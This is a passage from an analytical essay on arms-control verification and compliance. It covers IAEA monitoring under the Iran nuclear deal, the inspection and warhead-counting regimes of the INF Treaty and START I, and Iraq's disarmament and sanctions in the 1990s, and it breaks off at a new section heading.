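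These measures covered the declared sites. The agreement also covered the materials and parts needed for a secret plant, to make one harder to build. Inspectors tracked all uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant at Isfahan, an arrangement meant to last 25 years. For 20 years they were to count and number every rotor tube, the part of a centrifuge that spins, and every bellows, a flexible joint inside it. They also watched the machines that made these parts and tested the carbon fiber that went into them. To equip a secret plant, Iran would therefore have needed a second, hidden supply chain, with more places where it might be caught.

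Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors access to more places. If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it had to give its reasons and ask for an explanation before requesting access. Iran then had 14 days to satisfy the agency, either by letting inspectors in or by other means. If Iran did not, the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the EU, had seven days to say what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the eight members could decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote the others.

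The whole process could take 24 days. That is enough time to remove computers or explosives equipment, but uranium is much harder to clean up. South African officials had concluded that even three years of cleaning would leave traces at their enrichment plant. The time limit therefore suited a search for hidden enrichment better than a search for weapon design work.

### Overruns and disputes

On February 17, 2016, a month after Implementation Day, the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in Iran. A week later Iran shipped out 20 tonnes. Rauf, in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, reports that the United States bought 32 tonnes that year for $8.6 million to help Iran stay under the heavy water limit.

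The second overrun looks more deliberate. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised the issue with Iran on November 2, when the stock had reached 130.0 tonnes. Six days later it was 130.1 tonnes, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). Iran shipped 11 tonnes to Oman on November 19, and the IAEA verified the shipment at its destination on December 6.

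Iran denied that 130 tonnes was a fixed cap on its heavy water. Under the agreement, that amount is an estimate of Iran's needs, and Iran will make any excess available for export. Iran argued that it could keep the excess if nobody wanted to buy it. The other parties disagreed. Two days before Implementation Day, the Joint Commission (2016) had approved a rule that heavy water above 130 tonnes had to leave Iran and stay abroad, subject to IAEA checks, until Iran sold it. Both overruns ended when Iran shipped heavy water abroad under this rule.

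Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal*, call the rule a loophole because Iran still owned the water it sent to Oman. By their count, Iran sent 81 tonnes there, most of which it would otherwise have had to dilute or not produce. The rule did let Iran keep producing heavy water, but the water in Oman was outside the country, and Iran had no working reactor that could use it to make plutonium in useful amounts.

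In January 2017, the Joint Commission also agreed not to count enriched uranium stuck in pipes and equipment at Isfahan if Iran could not recover it (Joint Commission, 2017). The next month, Iran's counted stock was 101.7 kilograms, with another 99.9 kilograms stuck in the equipment, according to *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit* (Murphy, 2017). Without the exemption, Iran's stock would have been 201.6 kilograms, about a kilogram under the limit.

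Another dispute was about the word "roughly". Iran's research plan allowed it to run roughly ten IR-6 centrifuges, a more advanced model, and it reportedly ran as many as thirteen. Jarrett Blanc and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2017) report that the United States and its European partners settled on a limit of eleven. Iran complied without accepting their interpretation. Blanc had helped carry out the deal at the State Department, but the account agrees with the IAEA's finding that Iran's centrifuge research stayed within the limits.

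These disputes are good evidence for one part of the reciprocal-steps view. Because the IAEA could measure small violations, the other parties could demand small corrections without threatening to end the deal. It is harder to show that matched steps kept Iran within the main limits. After January 2016, the next large exchange could be almost eight years away, and fear of renewed sanctions could have kept Iran there in the meantime. Iran had sanctions relief to lose, though it complained of getting too little, and any of the Western powers could restore UN sanctions through snapback.

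The IAEA published its May 2018 report 16 days after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal. Inspectors had visited every site they needed to see under the Additional Protocol, though the agency asked for more "timely and proactive cooperation". The agency was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, so the clean record applied only to the declared program. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* argues that the agency's reports were too short for outsiders to check the one-year breakout time. That criticism was reasonable, since the first report was only seven pages long.

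### Objections to the terms

Many critics accepted that Iran was keeping to the main limits but objected to the limits themselves, which would begin to expire in January 2026 for centrifuges and in January 2031 for enrichment and uranium stocks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examines when Iran could legally get its breakout time down to four weeks. After the deal's tenth year, Iran could build up to 200 complete IR-8 centrifuges a year. Iran's atomic energy chief said that the IR-8 produced 24 SWU, against less than 2 for an IR-1. If he was right, about 420 IR-8s could match the capacity of the whole plant permitted at Natanz.

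Supporters replied that some obligations lasted longer. Monitoring of uranium ore would continue until 2041, and the ban on weapon design work had no end date. Those measures would help expose a secret program but would not slow an open one. The critics were right that breakout time would eventually shrink, but the alternative in 2015 was a breakout time of about two months with much weaker inspection.

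The agreement also left out missiles. An earlier Security Council resolution had prohibited Iran from working on missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council (2015) only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry them, and the JCPOA states that the resolution's provisions are not part of the deal. A missile test therefore could not breach the JCPOA. The Trump administration cited missile tests as a sign of bad faith. Blanc and Acton replied that the tests had no bearing on whether Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

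Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, raised the issue of access to military sites in September 2017. Iranian leaders had declared these sites closed to inspectors, and Iran had done secret nuclear work at such sites before. But the agreement made no exception for them, and Amano said that the IAEA had access to locations whether they were civilian or military. By October 2017 the agency had taken no access dispute to the Joint Commission. This suggests that Iran had not blocked a request, but also that nobody had tested the 24-day procedure. Amano was less confident about verifying the ban on weapon design work, where he said "our tools are limited".

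The last major objection to the deal was based on a large collection of nuclear documents that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television on April 30. They described an organized effort to design a nuclear weapon, most of it before the end of 2003. Netanyahu argued that Iran had lied to obtain the deal and had kept its knowledge for later use. Iran called the documents fake. Defenders of the deal replied that the IAEA had already reported such an effort in 2015 and had found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. They added that Iran's dishonesty was the reason for having strict inspections.

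The archive exposed a gap in the JCPOA's exchange of steps. Iran had to complete an IAEA inquiry into its past work before Implementation Day, but it would have received the same sanctions relief whether or not its answers were true. The archive did not show that Iran had exceeded any of the deal's numerical limits.

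## The INF Treaty, START I and the case for countable limits

Under the INF Treaty and START I, each superpower inspected the other, whereas Iran let inspectors count its centrifuges but had no right to inspect anything in the United States. No outside body checked the superpowers' results, and nobody was strong enough to punish either of them for cheating, yet both made the cuts they had promised.

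One explanation is that the treaties limited things that are easy to count. A nuclear missile is large, comes from a known factory and sits at a known base, so each side can count the other's missiles for itself. A government that cheats on any useful scale should then expect its rival to notice and respond in kind. On this view, two equal powers don't need an enforcer, because neither expects to gain by cheating.

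### What the INF Treaty eliminated

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that threatened Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to base new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, and the first arrived in late 1983. President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987, and it took effect on June 1, 1988. The treaty set the limit at zero, which made checking compliance simpler because even one missile found after the deadline would be a violation.

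The two sides began by exchanging data. The United States declared 846 missiles at 31 sites and the Soviet Union 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The lists gave the coordinates of each site, the number of missiles and launchers there, and the length, diameter and weight of every type. The parties updated them twice a year.

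Inspectors then checked the lists in baseline inspections from July 1 to August 29, 1988. A team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site to inspect. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last 24 hours. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. They carried tape measures, scales, flashlights and Polaroid cameras. One team from each side also measured a sample of every type of missile, and later teams used those figures as their standard.

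Inspectors watched every elimination. The Soviet Union blew up most of its missiles and destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them. The treaty allowed up to 100 such launches in the first six months. The United States burned out the rocket motors of its Pershing missiles, crushed the casings, and cut up its cruise missiles. Both sides cut up their launch vehicles.

| Country | Missile | Number eliminated | Last one destroyed |
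|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing IA | 169 | July 6, 1989 |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | May 1, 1991 |
| United States | Pershing II | 234 | May 6, 1991 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | 718 | July 25, 1989 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 | 239 | October 27, 1989 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 | May 22, 1990 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | By mid-1989 |
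| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 | May 12, 1991 |

The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in total. The Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20 launch vehicles on May 28, 1991, a few days before the deadline. Both sides ended with equal numbers, which required the Soviet Union to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. To prevent either side from being far ahead near the end of the process, the negotiators agreed that from the 29th month neither could keep launchers for missiles with more than 171 warheads in total, which limited the Soviet Union to 57 SS-20s.

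### Watching bases and factory gates

After the baseline round, each side could make short-notice visits to any declared site, including closed ones, except former factories. The annual quota was 20 visits for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Each side used all 60 of its visits in the first three years.

Satellites monitored missile sites between inspections. Up to six times a year during the INF Treaty's first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to display the longer-range mobile missiles at a base. The Soviets then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and launchers into the open.

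The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the Soviets could have passed off an SS-20 as an SS-25.

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived in Votkinsk. They watched the factory gate around the clock and patrolled the fence, but they could not enter the plant. They could X-ray a canister to measure the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 meters long in an SS-20 and 3.07 meters in an SS-25. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They could stop and measure any vehicle large enough to carry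 the missile's first stage.

Some former SS-20 bases now housed SS-25s, so inspectors had to check that the missile canisters there did not contain SS-20s. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 three, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. If the reading differed by more than 50 percent from an agreed benchmark, the Soviets had to open the canister.

All these inspections took place at sites the two governments had declared. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, said "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime". To find missiles hidden elsewhere, the United States would have had to rely on satellites and spies. But the treaty also banned production and flight tests, so a hidden force would have been hard to expand or keep reliable.

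### How START I counted warheads

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on July 31, 1991. It covered intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. Because it reduced these forces without abolishing them, inspectors could no longer treat any missile they found as a violation. The treaty text, which the US State Department published as *START Treaty*, set limits in three phases.

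| Years after entry into force | Missiles and bombers | Counted warheads | Counted warheads on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 7 (December 2001) | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Warheads are much harder to count than missiles because they are small and sit under the nose cone, and crews can add or remove them. START I therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever it really carried. Each SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, counted as ten warheads.

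Suppose Russia has 40 SS-18 silos and has put only six warheads on each missile. The missiles carry 240 warheads, but under the treaty each counts as carrying ten, for a total of 400. The United States can confirm that total by using satellites to count silos. Confirming the 240 would require inspectors to look under every nose cone, and Russia could put the other 160 warheads back after they left. An empty silo still counts as full until Russia converts or destroys it, so Russia gains nothing by hiding a missile during a count. Inspectors then check some of the missiles to make sure that none carries more than ten warheads. They do not have to establish how many fewer it carries, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out.

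A government could ask for some types of missile to be counted as carrying fewer warheads, within limits. If it removed more than two warheads from each missile of a type, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

For a new type of missile, the warhead count was generally the largest number of warheads the missile had released in a flight test, including simulated releases. To let the other side check this, START I required each country to broadcast the measurements a missile makes in flight, known as telemetry, and to hand over recordings afterward. Encryption was forbidden except on a few flights a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this data also helped the United States verify that Moscow was not adding warheads to its existing missiles.

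The bomber rules were less strict. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, so together they added 1,500 warheads to the official total and could carry 3,000. Each of the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight warheads but could carry 16. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* correctly objects that a country could deploy significantly more than 6,000 warheads under these rules. The START I totals are therefore good evidence of compliance but poor estimates of the size of the arsenals.

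The 2010 successor treaty counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes. By then the two countries had more than twenty years of practice with inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For instance, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

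### What START I inspectors could do

START I provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, as well as permanent monitoring at factories that made mobile missiles. The INF Treaty had already used several of these inspections, including baseline visits, checks on updated data, and visits to watch eliminations or confirm that a site had closed. Inspections of warheads on missiles were new, as were suspect-site inspections, in which inspectors looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles. Each side also had to exhibit its missiles and bombers so the other could measure them and learn to tell the types apart.

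Mobile missiles needed extra rules because they are much easier to hide than silos. Each missile had a unique identifying mark. The launchers had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. After a large exercise, inspectors could visit a base to check that the launchers there and those still away together did not exceed the declared number. Up to seven times a year, each side could also ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open, starting within twelve hours of the request.

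The former Soviet states made many of their cuts early. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were down to 1,577 missiles and bombers by October 1998, more than three years before they had to get below 1,600. They still had 7,540 counted warheads. By the final deadline in December 2001, the United States and Russia had each fallen below 6,000, down from more than 10,000 on each side in 1990.

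### Enforcement without an enforcer

Two-party treaties rarely use outside inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 verification arrangements in two-party arms control agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58. START I also named no judge and listed no penalties. If one side cheated, the other could complain, stop its own reductions, or leave the treaty on six months' notice and build more weapons. Unlike Libya or Iran, both superpowers had the money and factories to make that threat believable in 1987.

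Small violations were almost pointless because the arsenals were so large. Ten extra SS-18s would have given Russia 100 more warheads, less than 2 percent of the START I limit, while the United States kept thousands to retaliate with. A violation large enough to matter would have required many missiles, along with crews, bases and flight tests, and satellites would probably have detected some of this.

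Each side also wanted the other's missiles gone. The INF Treaty removed the Soviet SS-20s that worried Western Europe and the American missiles that had arrived there since 1983. A government that broke the treaty risked bringing the other side's missiles back.

Reciprocity worked in everyday matters too. Harahan describes how the treatment of inspectors at one factory affected the treatment of those at the other. The Americans at Votkinsk moved into permanent housing in the spring of 1989, about two weeks before the Soviets near Magna moved into theirs. Some of the officers came to trust each other. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had the greatest respect for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with, although he had told a reporter during the inspections that he was "paid to be skeptical".

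### How the two sides settled disputes

The most serious INF inspection dispute was over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The Americans had it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials raised objections about safety, operating procedures and the storage of the recordings. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound for eight days. On March 9 the Soviets took it away and then sent out two more missiles without scans.

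The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine scan railcars. It was in use by the end of the month. In the meantime, the Americans checked the missiles by measuring the railcars by hand, and the Soviets opened the first canister when asked. These checks let the United States press its complaint without having to assume that SS-20s were leaving the plant.

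Inspectors settled smaller questions on the spot. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs, and wondered whether the United States had an undeclared model. Their American escort explained the difference, and the inspectors did not report it as a treaty problem. Questions that inspectors could not settle went to a joint commission in Geneva, where the two governments also agreed on detailed inspection procedures.

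START I had a similar body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked. Much of its work was mundane. In 1995, for example, the United States complained that Russia was flying inspectors in AN-12 aircraft not equipped for passengers. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records that Russia promised to end the practice.

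Russia's complaints in 1998 were more serious. Russia questioned the number of warheads counted for the American Trident II submarine missile and said the United States would not allow full inspections of what the missile carried. It also accused the Americans of destroying MX missiles improperly and repairing B-1B bombers at the wrong bases. The United States said it was complying. The commission was still discussing these complaints that October, so the two sides had contained the dispute, at least for a time, but had not resolved it. The Trident complaint also showed a limit of the counting rules, which work only if inspectors can see that a missile carries no more than its assigned number of warheads.

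### Counting rules or the end of the Cold War

Relations between the superpowers improved during the same years, so perhaps they would have complied with almost any agreement. Politics explains much of the decision to sign. Soviet leaders refused Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, although the missiles were as countable then as in 1987. The United States had been asking for on-site inspections for more than thirty years. Moscow's position changed after American missiles arrived in Europe and Gorbachev came to power in 1985. By July 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted data exchange and on-site inspection in principle, according to *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021).

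The end of the Cold War is a weaker explanation for compliance with the INF Treaty. By October 27, 1989, two weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, the Soviet Union had destroyed all 957 of its SS-12s and SS-23s, more than half the missiles it had declared. Relations were already improving, but the two countries still led opposing alliances, and the United States did not simply trust the Soviet Union to comply.

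START I is a poorer test. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, and Russia inherited most of an arsenal it could hardly afford. Russia was also receiving American aid to dismantle weapons, so the two sides were no longer financial equals. The early cuts in missiles and bombers suggest that Russia and its neighbors would have given up many of these weapons without a treaty. Inspections were still useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) notes that both countries would want to monitor each other even if they trusted each other's intentions more after the Cold War.

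SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. Baker reports that the superpowers are widely thought to have mostly complied with such treaties, so countable limits could hold while the Cold War continued. But SALT I required little of either side. Reagan complained in 1987 that past treaties had only codified the status quo or a new buildup. Countable limits also did not guarantee lasting compliance. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

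The best evidence that countability mattered is the Soviet Union's record on biological weapons, which were hard to count. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, in 1975, but then ran a large secret germ weapons program, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet government continued this banned program while destroying missiles that the United States could count. Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for treating the two kinds of weapon differently, but better relations with the United States cannot explain why they complied with only one of the two treaties.

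## Iraq in the 1990s and the case for assurance

Each superpower could rebuild its forces if the other cheated, so neither had to rely much on the other's promises. Iraq had no such protection after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. If it gave up its weapons, it could only hope that the countries that had defeated it would lift their sanctions. Iraq destroyed nearly all its banned weapons within a few years, but the sanctions stayed. In 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors.

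In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly argues that Iraq stopped because Saddam Hussein no longer believed that complying would end the punishment.

### Why a target may doubt the promise

A government that wants others to believe its threat may move troops to a border, recruit allies or get its legislature to pass sanctions. Each step also gives the target a reason to expect punishment even if it complies. The troops may invade anyway, the allies may have demands of their own, and the legislature may refuse to lift the sanctions. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

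The invented figures below show how a more credible threat can work less well. The target values its weapons at 30 and would lose 100 if punished. It should therefore comply only if complying reduces its expected punishment by more than 30.

| Situation | Chance of punishment if it refuses | Chance of punishment if it complies | Expected punishment avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | 60% | 10% | 50 | Comply |
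| After a military buildup | 95% | 75% | 20 | Refuse |
| Same buildup, punishment twice as severe | 95% | 75% | 40 | Comply |
| Punishment certain either way | 100% | 100% | 0 | Refuse |

In the third row, a harsher punishment makes up for weak assurance, and Pauly agrees that targets take bigger risks to avoid worse punishments. In the last row, no punishment is harsh enough to work.

Pauly identifies three reasons why a target may doubt even a sincere promise. One is that the same punishment may enforce several demands, so it may continue after the target meets one of them, as South Africa's government expected while it kept apartheid. The remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that each concession brings some relief.

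Another is spoilers, such as an ally or a legislature that wants more from the target than the negotiating government does. That government can buy them off or keep them out of the talks, as Washington kept John Bolton out of the Libyan negotiations.

The target may also fear that a confession will reveal offenses its opponents didn't know about and lead to new demands or an attack. Its opponents can reduce this fear by showing how much they already know, as the CIA did when it gave Libya the recording of its nuclear chief.

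These remedies take effort and political capital. A government that has already decided on war has little reason to bother with them, so adopting them also gives the target some evidence that the offer is sincere.

### The terms for lifting sanctions

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted on April 3, 1991, prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. UNSCOM, the new UN inspection commission, was responsible for everything except the nuclear program, which the IAEA handled. The Council had imposed sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, Iraq could export oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

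The resolution did not make sanctions relief automatic. The Council had to vote for it, and the United States or Britain could veto it. The snapback provision in the later Iran deal reversed this default. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, suggests that relief from existing sanctions is harder to promise credibly than not attacking, because the coercing government has to act to deliver relief.

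Iraq badly needed relief from sanctions. Before the war it had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. In late 1991 Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers, told colleagues that the country was collapsing.

### Disarming in secret

In an Oxford lecture based on Iraqi archives, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described how the government decided what to declare. Its weapons scientists recommended telling the inspectors everything, since Iraq could hardly hide programs with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and ordered officials to declare only what foreigners already knew. They expected the inspections to last a few months.

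The plan failed almost immediately. Inspectors photographed a truck convoy carrying equipment that Iraq could only have used in a nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and offered officials the excuse that they might have misread the resolution. The officials insisted that no such program existed, but admitted to it within days.

Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. It secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground instead of handing them over, and it destroyed most of the records that could have proved the weapons were gone. Several officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to more hidden weapons. The government also hoped that destroying the weapons would make its false declarations true.

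At least at first, Iraq had motives for concealment besides fear of confessing. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume soon after the ceasefire. Obeidi initially thought the cover-ups were meant to preserve the program, but by 1993 he had come to see them mainly as a reaction to foreign pressure.

### The verification trap

Suppose Iraq had 3,000 chemical shells left after its war with Iran and secretly blew up all of them. Inspectors later dig up the remains of 2,400. The other 600 may be in fragments too small to count, or intact in a bunker. The inspectors can't be sure that Iraq started with 3,000, because it destroyed the records. If they had watched the destruction, they could have counted the shells themselves.

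South Africa had also disarmed in secret, but inspectors could still measure its uranium. Burned nerve agent leaves nothing comparable to measure.

More searching would not necessarily have helped. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. If inspectors would find such weapons half the time, an unsuccessful search should lower the estimate to 33 percent. If the analyst believes Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would miss them 95 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 49 percent.

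In October 1991, the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve future options, and much less because it feared exposure of its past. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time but says nobody seriously revisited it. By 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened the region and that the remaining problem was accounting.

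Iraq's confessions then made it look less trustworthy. In July 1995 it admitted to making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On August 7, Kamil fled to Jordan after a family quarrel and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence officers. Saddam's officials quickly listed everything he might reveal. They moved boxes of documents, photographs and computer disks to a chicken farm Kamil owned and hinted that inspectors should look there.

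In 1995, Iraq released documents showing that it had hidden biological bombs and missile warheads for four years. A CIA review concluded in 2004 that the release had been a real attempt to come clean while saving face, but at the time analysts took the four years of hiding as proof that Iraq could hide more. UNSCOM began a new investigation into Iraq's concealment methods and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

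In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how Iraq's leaders had to choose between new revelations and continued denial, either of which made sanctions relief unlikely. Even when Saddam ordered full cooperation, some subordinates refused to believe the order or hid documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for a new government.

### What the recordings show

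Saddam taped many meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. In August 1991 he was already complaining that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. But Iraq was still hiding its biological weapons program then, so it had hardly earned sanctions relief.

In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories and laboratories, which it had resisted for two years, hoping the Council would lift sanctions immediately. A year later, with sanctions still in place, Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait to force a decision on them but backed down. By early 1995 Aziz was predicting that Washington would refuse relief for political reasons once it ran out of technical objections.

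American officials later confirmed much of this prediction. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She also called for a new government in Baghdad. In October 1998, Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that lifting sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders.

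Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, briefly relented in November under threat of attack, and then stopped again. Inspectors left on December 16, just before four days of American and British air strikes. At a meeting shortly before the break, Saddam said, "We have nothing; not even one screw," but worried that even his own advisers might think he had kept some weapons.

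In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the chapter on Iraq, Pauly rates how Saddam saw the threats and assurances in each period.

| Period | Credibility of assurance | Threat | What Iraq did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | High | Credible and severe | Admitted inspectors and secretly destroyed weapons |
| 1991–93 | Medium | Credible and severe | Confessed to what inspectors could show; accepted long-term monitoring |
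| 1994 | Low | Credible and severe | Moved troops toward Kuwait |
| 1995 | Medium | Credible but less severe | Gave up the documents at the chicken farm |
| 1996–98 | Low | Credible but less severe | Stopped cooperating with inspectors |
| 2002 | Low | More credible than before, and severe | Let inspectors return |
| 2003 | Lower still | More credible and more severe than before | Made no further concessions, by Pauly's count |

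The threat was credible throughout, so its credibility can't explain why Iraq made concessions in some years and refused in others. Until 2002, the assurance ratings match Iraq's behavior much better. But they are Pauly's own judgments, and the one for 1995 is debatable. Kamil's defection made further secrecy pointless without making Washington any readier to lift sanctions, and an ordinary cheater about to be caught might also have confessed.

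### The return of inspectors in 2002

Pauly concedes that the theory fails in 2002. Saddam let inspectors back in after the Security Council passed Resolution 1441 that November, even though he had little reason to expect that cooperation would save him. This may be partly because he had almost nothing left to give up. If the weapons in the first table were worth nothing, the target should comply for even a small chance of avoiding punishment.

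The verification trap persisted. Iraqi officials told staff not to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication, in case eavesdroppers misunderstood, and outsiders took such precautions as signs of a cover-up. Saddam's aides proposed ways to resolve the old accounting questions, and Blix, by then the chief UN inspector, thought these could be carried out within months. The invasion began in March 2003, before anyone could try them.

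Better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. President Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go", and in March 2003 he said privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into those who think the main aim was to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism and those who think it was to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, Iraq could not have satisfied Washington by disarming. Pauly accepts that from 1998 the problem was partly the size of the demand, since no leader will give up power to escape sanctions.

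### Other explanations of the failure

Many people believe that Saddam deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had banned weapons in order to deter Iran. He told the FBI as much after his capture, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, took a similar view in *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report. Its interviews with former officials leave little doubt that Saddam saw Iran as Iraq's main enemy.

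The evidence for a deliberate bluff is weaker. The same report acknowledges that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and that many detainees feared prosecution and slanted their answers. UN inspectors suggested the Iran explanation as early as 1992, and Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of them later worked on the postwar investigation. Iraq also publicly denied having weapons and tried hardest to hide its biological program, which could not deter Iran if Iran didn't know about it.

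Pauly found no new support in the Iraqi records for the idea that Saddam was bluffing. A recorded order to leave Iran in doubt would be strong evidence of a bluff. In early 2002, Iraqi officials debated whether to publish their old weapons declarations in newspapers. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they worried about exposing former suppliers and breaking nonproliferation rules, and raised military security concerns only about missiles. Saddam also told his American questioners that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake, but he might have regretted it even if it had been part of a failed bluff.

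Another explanation is that Iraq's lies gave other governments good reason not to believe it. According to Time magazine's summary of the CIA's own review, analysts believed Saddam was still lying about having weapons because he had lied about it before. The Iraq Survey Group also reported that he wanted to rebuild some of his programs once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. Even a government that believed Iraq had disarmed could therefore have had a reason to keep sanctions.

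This explanation is strongest for the years before August 1995, when Iraq was still hiding a weapons program and had not given the Council a full declaration that it could reward. To distinguish it from the assurance view, historians would need to know what Washington and London planned to do if inspectors gave Iraq a clean report in those years. Albright's statement suggests that the United States would have blocked sanctions relief, but she made it after Iraq's worst lies had come out.

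A third possible explanation is that Saddam defied the inspectors because he expected divisions in the Security Council to make the sanctions collapse. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Iraq gave oil and trade contracts to companies whose governments might help it in the Council. The Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping sanctions in practice.

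But the divisions could also encourage Iraq to cooperate. In May 1995 Aziz wanted to admit the biological program because the gap in Iraq's account had made it hard for France and Russia to defend Iraq. Pauly sees the United States as a spoiler that could block relief other members were willing to give.

The period from 1996 to 1998 is the hardest to interpret because two changes that could each have made defiance more attractive happened at about the same time. The Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, began in late 1996 and rescued Iraq's economy, just as its leaders were losing hope of formal sanctions relief. We would expect Saddam's officials to have discussed how long they needed to hold out if he was waiting for sanctions to collapse, or the futility of further concessions if he had given up on relief. The recordings Pauly quotes mostly fit the second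 explanation, but the oil contracts show that Iraq was also working to make sanctions collapse.

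## Whether pressure caused disarmament or hastened a choice already made

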